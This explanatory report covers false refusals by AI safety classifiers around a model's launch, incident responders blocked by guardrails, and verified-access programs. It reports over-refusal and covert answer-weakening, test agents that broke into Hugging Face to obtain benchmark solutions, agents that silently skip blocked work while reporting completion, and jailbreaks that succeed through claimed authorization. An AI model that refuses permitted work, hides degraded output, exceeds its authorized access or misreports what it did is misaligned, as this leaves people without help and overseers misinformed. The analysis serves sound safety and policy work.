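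The zero for computer security is less reassuring than it looks, because exam questions don't much resemble security work. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

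Organizations that run AI benchmarks ran into the same blocks. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models on public and private benchmarks, scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18 percent and 55.56 percent. The gap consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus then got right, so Fable must have refused at least 37 percent of the test. On Vals' overall index, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points, which is another example of how little an average can reveal about the worst-affected fields.

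The measured rate of interruptions depended heavily on the mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported refusals on about 35 percent of tasks.

A later comparison suggests how much the safeguards reduce performance. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. Some of the tasks behind that gap of about five points may be ones Anthropic meant to block, so the gap isn't an error rate either.

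### Limits that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that acted without telling the user. By design, it weakened the model's answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, its main safety document, disclosed the practice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

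Hidden limits make false denials almost impossible for outsiders to find. Users can't appeal a denial they don't know about, and a tester will record the weak answer as a failure of the model. Although 0.03 percent is only 300 requests in a million, anyone who got a poor answer about AI development had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

Researchers objected within hours. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, though they were frustrating, but called the hidden limits the damaging part. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

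The day after the launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and promised to make the limits visible. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) lists a June 11 correction to the description of these safeguards.

Anthropic's developer account wrote that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. An attacker who can see which requests fail can keep rewording them until one succeeds. The provider then has to block more requests like it, including harmless ones.

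### Why Anthropic blocked so widely, and the critics' reply

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, because the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months. People in other fields could use Fable in the meantime.

Anthropic's argument depends on how much harm a single mistake could do. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work can also involve the same steps. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and those who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

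A wide safety margin also limits what an attacker gains from a minor jailbreak, because the blocked requests closest to the classifier's boundary are probably harmless. Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June that led to Fable's temporary withdrawal, and Anthropic considered it a minor jailbreak of this kind. The bypass got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

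Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, programmers were interrupted more often to block something that weaker models could already do. The classifier may also have stopped more dangerous uses of the technique, but Anthropic gave no figure for this.

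Critics replied that wide blocks hinder people doing useful work. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits on AI development would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while restricting others, which would increase its advantage. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the release, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

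Anthropic's case for blocking requests is stronger in virology than in secure coding, because a single dangerous virology request that gets through could be catastrophic. The case is weakest for requests such as the giraffe question, where blocking prevents almost no harm. Blocking these is defensible only until the company has a classifier that can tell them apart from dangerous research.

### The August retuning and later changes

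Anthropic released a narrower biology classifier in August. To build it, the company first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it created new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

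In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which a request goes to a less capable model, dropped by about 85 percent. The company expected users to see far fewer of them when asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

An 85 percent drop in fallbacks is not necessarily an 85 percent drop in false denials. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were requests that Anthropic wanted to stop. If the new one stops the same 100 and 50 others, precision (the share of fallbacks that were correct) rises from 10 to 67 percent. If it stops 60 of the 100 and 90 others, fallbacks still drop by 85 percent, but precision is 40 percent and 40 requests that Anthropic wanted to stop go through. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a missed-abuse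 rate, so outsiders can't tell how close the real result was to either case. The first version blocked so many everyday questions that the large drop in those blocks is probably a real improvement.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, had 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The first figure is probably the August change reported again, since a second cut of the same size would leave biology fallbacks at about 2 percent of their original number. The cybersecurity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which users it covers, or whether the starting point was the June launch or the stricter classifier that followed. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable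 5 at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong. On its help page for the Fable models, the company gives no percentage for the new version but tells people doing cybersecurity work to "expect high fallback rates". So security professionals can't assume that the September reductions solved their problem.

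### What makes a denial usable

Some false denials will remain after any retuning, but a provider can reduce the harm from each one. Users first need to know that a denial has happened. Claude's apps display a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in the June benchmark tests, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

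A denial should also give its reason in a form that software can read. If a program receives a category such as "bio", it can send the request to another model or ask a person what to do. In the MMLU test, which ran through Claude Code, a question about giraffes instead got a general error stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. The message was wrong, and it gave the program no category to act on.

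A denial should leave the rest of the session working. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that when one AI agent hands tasks to others, a single mistaken denial can spread and halt the session that started them. Falling back to a weaker model avoids the halt but can leave the user on that model for longer than necessary. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page. Switching back may cause another block if the original request is still in the conversation. Editing that request often helps, but is little use if the trigger was a file or web page that someone else wrote. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation while they decide whether to reword the request or send it to a weaker model, though even a short pause can be harmful during a live attack.

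Users need a way to challenge denials. Anthropic's users can run a feedback command in Claude Code, click thumbs-down on a fallback in the apps, or submit an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic uses these reports to tune its classifiers, which may help future users more than the person who was denied. If it also published how many reports it received and upheld, outsiders would have a first estimate of false denials, though it would have the same bias as other appeals.

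### What a block reveals

Users can learn about the material they submitted from the fact that it was blocked. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders treat blocks meant to hinder attackers as possible signs of a security problem.

Suppose a company asks a model to review its code file by file, and 2 percent of the files contain a serious flaw. The classifier blocks the review of 40 percent of the flawed files and 5 percent of the others. A blocked file then has a 14 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, up from 2 percent. Most blocked files have no serious flaw, but the company can use the blocks to decide which files to check first.

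An attacker who submits someone else's code gets the same hint. The provider could remove the hint by hiding the block, but then the defender would lose it too and might take a deliberately weakened review as evidence that the code is safe.

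## When AI models refuse people responding to an attack

The harm from a false denial depends on what the user was doing. A biology student whose question about giraffes gets blocked can reword it or open a textbook. Someone dealing with an intruder on her company's servers has much less time, and she needs the kind of help that cybersecurity classifiers are most likely to block.

### What responders have to submit

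A responder usually starts with a record of what the intruder did, such as the commands they ran, the files they left behind and the computers they connected to. She wants to know how the intruder got in, which passwords and keys they took, and whether they are still in the system. To get answers from an AI model, she has to give it the record, which might contain a script that copies every saved password on a machine, a disguised exploit, and the address of the command-and-control (C2) server that sends instructions to the intruder's software.

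A responder can't reword evidence the way someone asking how an attack technique works can soften a question. If she cuts the exploit out of the log, she can't use the model to find out what the exploit did. Letting an agent open the log by itself doesn't help either, since Anthropic's classifiers check files as well as typed text.

After writing a fix, a responder may want to test it by attacking her own system, which requires a working exploit. The Internet Archive did both in October 2026, during an emergency over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, who wrote that staff used Claude to fix their older versions of PHP and local models to run simulated attacks. Kahle didn't explain why they used different models for the two tasks. Claude may have refused to help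 with the attacks, or staff may have wanted to keep a working exploit on the Archive's own machines.

### Why delay costs more during an attack

In ordinary work, a blocked request delays the user by roughly the time it takes to do the job another way. During an intrusion, the attacker can use that time too. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attack carried out by a criminal's AI agents. If the agents worked at a steady pace, a two-hour delay in stopping them would have let them compromise about a third of those credentials.

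Each stolen credential also adds work, because someone has to revoke it and check what it gave access to. Meanwhile, the company may have to keep its service offline, as the Internet Archive did. Responders also often start late. In the PHP case, Amazon reported attacks as early as October 17, four days before the flaws became public.

Some incident response work is less urgent, though. After the intruder is out, the team still has to write a report and decide whom to notify, and a refusal at that stage does about as much harm as one in ordinary office work. A provider that wants to measure the harm from its refusals should therefore record whether the attack was still going on when each one occurred.

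### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of refusals during a real incident comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its production systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

| July 2026 | Event |
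|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's test agents begin exploiting a flaw in an internal package server to reach the internet |
| 10 | One agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network, links it to Hugging Face and informs the company |
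| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them. In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype it never meant to release and says GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster of machines.

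Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. To work out what the attacking agents had done, the company gave the attacker's log of more than 17,000 recorded events to its own AI agents, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Their task was to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. A later company timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600, in some 6,280 clusters.

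Hugging Face's responders first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. They had to submit large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and command-and-control data for analysis, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

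#### Which models refused, and whether it caused delay

Later accounts of the incident disagree on two points, the first of which is how many models refused. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes a single unnamed American model, and *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) refers to the company's "primary cloud LLM". But Hugging Face itself refers to "frontier models" and "providers", and *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) also uses the plural for the models. Hugging Face didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whose guardrails were responsible. The company also didn't specify whether the models refused or separate classifiers stopped the requests, although "blocked by the providers' safety guardrails" sounds more like classifiers.

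The other disagreement is about whether switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, says it did, but Hugging Face reports no delay. Hugging Face must have lost some time on the failed requests and the change of model, but that could have been minutes or most of a day. Its phrase "hours instead of days" compares AI with the usual way of doing the analysis, not with a hosted model that didn't refuse the requests.

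If Anthropic's classifiers were among those that blocked the work, they went against Anthropic's published standard, which lists log analysis and malware reverse engineering as work the company intends to allow. Other providers may set different limits.

#### What the incident does to the argument about guardrails

The case quickly became political. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a team under attack needs tools that won't refuse to look at malicious code and an account that won't be flagged for sending it. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in saying so, but his concern about flagged accounts is serious, because submitting 17,000 hostile commands might well be enough for OpenAI to suspend a customer's access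 to its cyber models.

Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It did complain that usage policies bound the defenders but not the attacker. At the time, the company thought the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

The attacker had no guardrails because OpenAI had removed them for a test, which weakens the complaint somewhat. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. So the incident is good evidence that guardrails can hinder responders, but it can't show that they fail to hinder attackers.

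### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode makes a tool for programming with AI agents. Its optional hosted service, Console, stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so that team members can use the models without seeing the keys. On the night of October 16, 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told affected customers that keys saved in their workspaces "may have been exposed". The company said that 1.4 percent of Console users were affected and that the breach was "related to a large-scale distillation attack", but it didn't explain the connection.

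The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) collects reports from users who found charges they didn't recognize, including one who put his losses at $1,700. As of October 19, OpenCode had not said that anyone had copied or used a key.

OpenCode's announcement is about exposed keys, not refusals, but the case shows how responding to an attack can work in practice. The attack continued after the company disclosed it. On October 18, its co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been "non stop trying to attack our systems" for 48 hours. OpenCode's staff therefore had to investigate one break-in while defending against other attempts, when even a short interruption could matter.

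Customers also had to respond to the breach. Each affected team needed to revoke its keys, find every program that used them, and search its usage records back to at least October 16 for requests it hadn't made. Most of the people doing this work were presumably programmers who had never considered applying to a verified-access program for security professionals. A provider that counts refusals only among security companies will miss any refusals these programmers received.

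### A test on requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how often models refuse responders, which one or two incidents can't establish. The team, from the data company Scale AI, used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The organizers had authorized all of this work, so the team treated every refusal as a mistake. Models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2 percent.

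| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero refusal rate for log analysis probably comes from how Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests, so it may not contradict Hugging Face's experience. They searched for keywords and put each request in the first of eight categories that matched, with log analysis last. A request about a log that also mentioned malware, an exploit or a breach therefore went into another category. The requests left in log analysis contained little that was likely to trigger a refusal, whereas Hugging Face's logs were full of exploits.

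The refusal rate for hardening is surprising because hardening is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work. The rate may be based on few requests, since 7 refusals out of 16 would produce it.

#### What happened when students said they had permission

Models refused 30.5 percent of requests that included words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2 percent of the rest. The two groups contained different requests, though Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent, and someone who writes "exploit" is often asking for something riskier. The words alone predicted refusals only slightly better than chance. A predictor that used the meaning of the whole request did much better, so the models were probably not reacting to single words.

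The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students stated their authorization, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6 percent of requests without such a statement. The rate reached 50 percent when the request also contained an attack word. That figure is much less reliable than it looks, because the study's other percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both.

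Students may have been more likely to mention permission when they were asking for something that sounded bad. To check this, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite requests without the statement of authorization, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence that the statement itself causes some refusals, though the rewrites sometimes changed other wording too. In their published example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and the rewrite changed the purpose from "to train our cyber athletes" to "to enhance our skills". Models can also answer the same request differently each time, so some refused requests would probably have gone through on a second try without any change.

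Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a jailbreak technique. Attackers do make such claims, and VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports on more than 1,000 recovered agent sessions in which an attacker made real break-ins look like authorized testing. But a claim of permission should make a model more suspicious only if attackers make such claims more often than responders do, and in a competition where everyone is a defender, that suspicion is always misplaced.

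#### How far the figures can be trusted

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the models' answers for set phrases, including "I can't help" and "potentially malicious". In malware analysis, "this file is potentially malicious" may be the correct answer, so the 34.3 percent refusal rate for that task could include many useful answers.

To check the method, three of the researchers read 200 answers. The phrase search had marked 50 percent of them as refusals, but the readers' majority vote marked only 35 percent. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That doesn't follow. The search marked only 12.2 percent of all the answers, so a sample in which it marked half can't be a simple random one. Suppose they took 100 marked answers and 100 unmarked ones. The two methods agreed on 80 percent of the sample, which means that 65 of the marked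 answers were real refusals and so were 5 of the unmarked ones. Applied to the whole set, this gives

0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123

or 12.3 percent, almost exactly the published rate, because the false alarms and the missed refusals cancel out. The overall figure may be about right even if the figures for single tasks are not.

The larger problem is that all three models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. Models have since become much better at understanding context, which should reduce refusals, but they have also become much more dangerous if misused, and developers have added blocking classifiers. The 12.2 percent could therefore be too high or too low for a 2026 model. The requests were also single questions, not the long logs that a responder would give an agent today. A provider could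 get a current figure fairly cheaply by running old incident records from willing customers through its own system.

### What a provider should track

The first thing to measure is the share of jobs that run into a denial, for each type of task, among customers the provider already knows to be responders. It should count jobs as well as requests. Suppose an agent works through a log of 17,000 events in 170 batches of 100, and the classifier wrongly blocks 2 percent of batches. If the blocks are independent, the chance that the whole job finishes without one is

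0.98¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03

A false-denial rate of 2 percent per request then means that 97 percent of such jobs hit at least one block. The true figure would be lower because real blocks tend to cluster, since one malicious file may trigger several. But a provider that looks only at the per-request rate could easily believe that it almost never blocks responders.

Security teams can keep the same count themselves, as Bianco recommends. They know which of their requests were part of a real incident, and the provider often doesn't.

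The second measure is the time from the first denial until the responder gets a usable answer from the same provider. The wait continues after the responder submits a form or hears back from support. If the responder gives up and goes elsewhere, the provider should record that the wait never ended, because leaving these cases out would make the average wait look short even when many responders never got a usable answer. Hugging Face had publicly described the blocks by July 16, but OpenAI brought it into its trusted-access program only after the two companies made contact on July 20. OpenAI may not have been one of the providers that blocked the work, but a wait that long would exceed the roughly two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

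Refusals partway through a session should be counted separately, because they waste more work than refusals at the start. A model that stops after 12,000 of 17,000 events has built up context about the attack that its replacement will lack. If the provider falls back to a weaker model, the responder also has to consider whether the rest of the analysis is as good. It would help to record how much of the job was done and whether the new model could continue from there or had to start again.

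Work that an agent leaves out without telling anyone is the hardest to measure. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent can't rephrase a refused request as a person would, and may leave a system exposed while reporting that it has finished. The danger is greater because the omissions aren't random. If 500 of the 17,000 events contain exploits, and an agent loses 400 of these to blocks along with 100 harmless ones, it can report that it processed 97 percent of the log even though it missed four-fifths of the events that matter most.

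Agents can make omissions visible by accounting for every item. For example, a report on 17,000 events might list 16,500 as analyzed and 500 as blocked. A provider can also test for silent omissions by planting known attacker actions in a log and checking which ones appear in the report. The score should distinguish between an agent that misses an action and one that reports it couldn't examine it, since a responder can then examine that action by hand.

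### Emergency access

Developers already offer defenders ways to get looser limits. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, for instance, takes applications for its cybersecurity program. But an application that takes days to review is of little use to someone whose servers are under attack. A provider could offer a faster route that temporarily lifts certain blocks while it checks the details.

Most of the checking can happen before an attack. A company could register its domain, its security staff and their phone numbers, then ask for access if it is attacked. The provider would then need to confirm only that an incident is under way and that the person asking is on the company's list. Someone else would have to vouch for companies that never registered.

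| Who could vouch | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A security lead named in advance | Can answer within minutes | The intruder may control their email |
| An incident-response firm working for the victim | Has seen the evidence and works outside the victim's network | Many small companies have no such firm on call |
| A government cybersecurity agency | Hard to impersonate | May not know about the incident yet, or may not answer at night |
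| Another provider dealing with the same breach | Already knows that the victim is real | May not know the person who is asking |

In both of the year's prominent cases, an outside party could have vouched for the defenders early. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was already working with outside forensic specialists and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenCode said the day after its breach that it was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each of those providers had direct reason to believe that OpenCode's staff were defending real systems.

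The tasks an emergency route allows matter as much as who can use it. Explaining commands in a log, decoding a payload and listing stolen credentials are fairly safe to allow, because an attacker learns little from an explanation of their own attack, though they would learn more from an explanation of someone else's malware. Writing a new exploit to test a fix is riskier, and a provider could reasonably withhold this help until a person has spoken to the responder.

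Suppose a provider receives 1,000 emergency requests in a year, 20 of them from attackers. If it grants every request immediately, all 20 attackers get access. If it first calls a phone number registered before the incident, it might stop 18 of them, but 50 real responders who don't pick up would face a long wait. Letting the other two attackers through is probably acceptable in order to help 930 responders quickly if the access only lets them have logs explained, but it might not be if they can get working exploits.

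### How an attacker could pose as a responder

Asking for proof of the incident is a poor way to test whether someone is responding to an attack or carried it out, because the attacker has the proof too. Attackers know which machines they entered and when, and they may have a better log than the victim does.

Proof of control over the company's systems has a similar flaw, because during an attack the intruder may control them too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected cloud credentials and reached administrator level on part of its infrastructure. An intruder with that access could sign in as the victim, ask for emergency access from the victim's own account, and approve the request from a stolen mailbox. The provider should therefore confirm the request through a channel set up before the attack and outside the affected network, such as a phone call to a named person or a hardware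 key kept in a drawer.

Emergency access should also belong to a person rather than an API key. If OpenCode's customers had attached emergency access to the keys they stored in Console, whoever took the keys could have gained that access too.

A patient attacker could register a real-looking company months ahead and then stage a break-in on its own servers. Anthropic says security research programs have already attracted this kind of fraud. Requiring an established account with a normal payment history would make the fraud harder, but it would also shut out some young companies. Limiting what responders can do with their access offers better protection, because the limits work even if the identity check fails. The provider could let the responder analyze any address that appears in the evidence but allow active tests only against systems the company had registered. A false responder who tried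 to attack a new target would then lose access.

Providers will want to keep a full record of what people do with emergency access so they can review it afterwards. This is a drawback for responders, whose logs may contain working passwords. Hugging Face counted it as a benefit of using GLM-5.2 that none of its credentials left its own systems. Storing the record with the customer keeps those passwords out of the provider's records, but an intruder who controls the customer's systems might be able to delete it. If the customer has an outside incident-response firm, that firm could hold the record instead.

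## Programs that verify users and relax the blocks

Defenders would need emergency access less if their accounts already had looser limits when an attack began. Anthropic and OpenAI offer this through verified-access programs. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and the developer then relaxes some blocks on their accounts.

### Why defenders get more than other users

Policy researchers call the idea behind these programs differential access. The developer controls who can use a dangerous capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. How strict the developer needs to be depends on the capability. It might offer everyone help with reading security alerts, and even promote that help to schools and hospitals, but limit exploit writing to people whose identity it has checked and whose use it monitors. If a model could match the hacking abilities of a national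 intelligence agency, the developer might give access to only a handful of organizations, or keep the model in-house and run security tests for others.

The case for differential access is that blocking everyone most hinders people who follow the rules. Attackers may have a stolen account or another model they can use instead, while a hospital's security team probably has neither.

Choosing which defenders get access is harder, because those who most need protection may be the least able to keep powerful access safe. A small hospital may have one person running all its computers. If it gets access to a model that writes exploits and someone steals the login, that access has made things worse. The developer could instead give access to a security firm that looks after fifty such hospitals, which makes the rules on using the model for clients very important.

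### Why a claim of permission is weak evidence

Asking users whether they are defenders is an unreliable way to identify them, because attackers can lie. Cisco's Talos group studied records of attackers' conversations with AI models, which coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex had left on the attackers' own machines. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that the attackers rarely needed sophisticated tricks, because simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get a model's help, across models and platforms.

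Campbell and colleagues found almost the reverse with the student defenders described earlier. Models were more likely to refuse them when they said they were authorized. The two studies used different models and requests, so their findings don't strictly conflict. Talos also saw only the records of attackers who had carelessly exposed them, and had no comparable records from legitimate users. But in both studies, the models reacted to a statement that anyone can type. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Biasini acknowledged that the models are "in a tough spot", since they also have to support people who do this work for a living.

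Evidence that takes effort to produce is more useful. Suppose 50,000 people ask a dual-use question and 100 of them are attackers, the same one-in-500 rate as before. Suppose also that 80 percent of the legitimate users can document their work, and that 4 percent of the attackers can fake or steal such documents.

| | Legitimate users | Attackers | Attackers as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can show documents | 39,920 | 4 | 1 in about 10,000 |
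| Can't show documents | 9,980 | 96 | 1 in about 105 |

Users who pass a document check are, as a group, about twenty times safer than the original pool of users. Most users without documents are also legitimate, so a provider that blocks all of them turns away about 104 legitimate users for each attacker.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's program had a single level of access. It now has three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

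| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorized penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
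| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include recent Opus and Sonnet models and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had opened only to approved partners in June. An independent bug hunter on a paid plan can now apply to use Mythos. The tiers change only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified security analyst has the same biology blocks as everyone else.

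Some activities remain off limits in every tier. Anthropic lists mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly catch careless people, since an attacker can leave out the intent.

The two-day target for Defense Access is nearly as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face. Red Team reviews were taking more than two weeks in early December because of high demand. An organization that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

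#### What applicants have to prove

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Anthropic can check the ID or the registration number, but the description is closer to the unsupported claims that worked for the attackers in Talos' records.

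Red Team Access requires evidence of the work itself, and the list depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership in an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for discovering a publicly cataloged vulnerability. A smaller firm without one has to supply all of the following:

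- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

An in-house team must show that its company has a serious security program, for example through a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of the testers' skill. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

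Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization that applies for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, since most of its defensive work fits the lowest tier.

#### Logins, keys and seats

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so Defense Access also requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. Under this rule, the attacker described earlier who used a stolen key for three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless he could steal the replacement key from the same place.

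From December 15, Defense Access will not allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that programs instead prove their identity to get a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key to leak. Members will also need phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine website. Organizations in the two higher tiers must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

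The caps on users limit how many logins a thief could target. If each account independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10 percent for a company with 20 approved users and 63 percent for one with 200. But on Claude's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, including people who never do security work. Enterprise and API customers can restrict it to a role or a workspace.

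The caps could also cause trouble in an emergency. In Anthropic's developer console, every organization administrator takes up a seat, and if a company exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under. A manager who adds two colleagues during an attack could put the company over its cap and cut off the whole team.

#### Records and client work

Anthropic requires program members to allow data retention so that it can look for misuse. However, organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program for internal work with zero data retention, which leaves Anthropic with fewer records of accounts that also have looser blocks.

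By default, members may work only on their own organization's systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval for each service or product, and each approval takes about a week. Anthropic accepts managed services, where the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work. It also accepts some defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but it doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its membership.

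These limits stop a verified firm from reselling unblocked access. They also delay the arrangement that would help the small hospital most, although a week's wait matters less if the firm applies before any client is under attack.

#### Differences between cloud platforms

| Where the customer uses Claude | Tiers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | All | An administrator assigns access to a workspace |
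| Claude Platform on AWS or Google Cloud | All | Link the cloud account before applying |
| Microsoft Foundry | All | Set up a Claude model, then link the subscription |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | All | Link the project and share data with Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | All | Have a retention exemption, until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is generally available |
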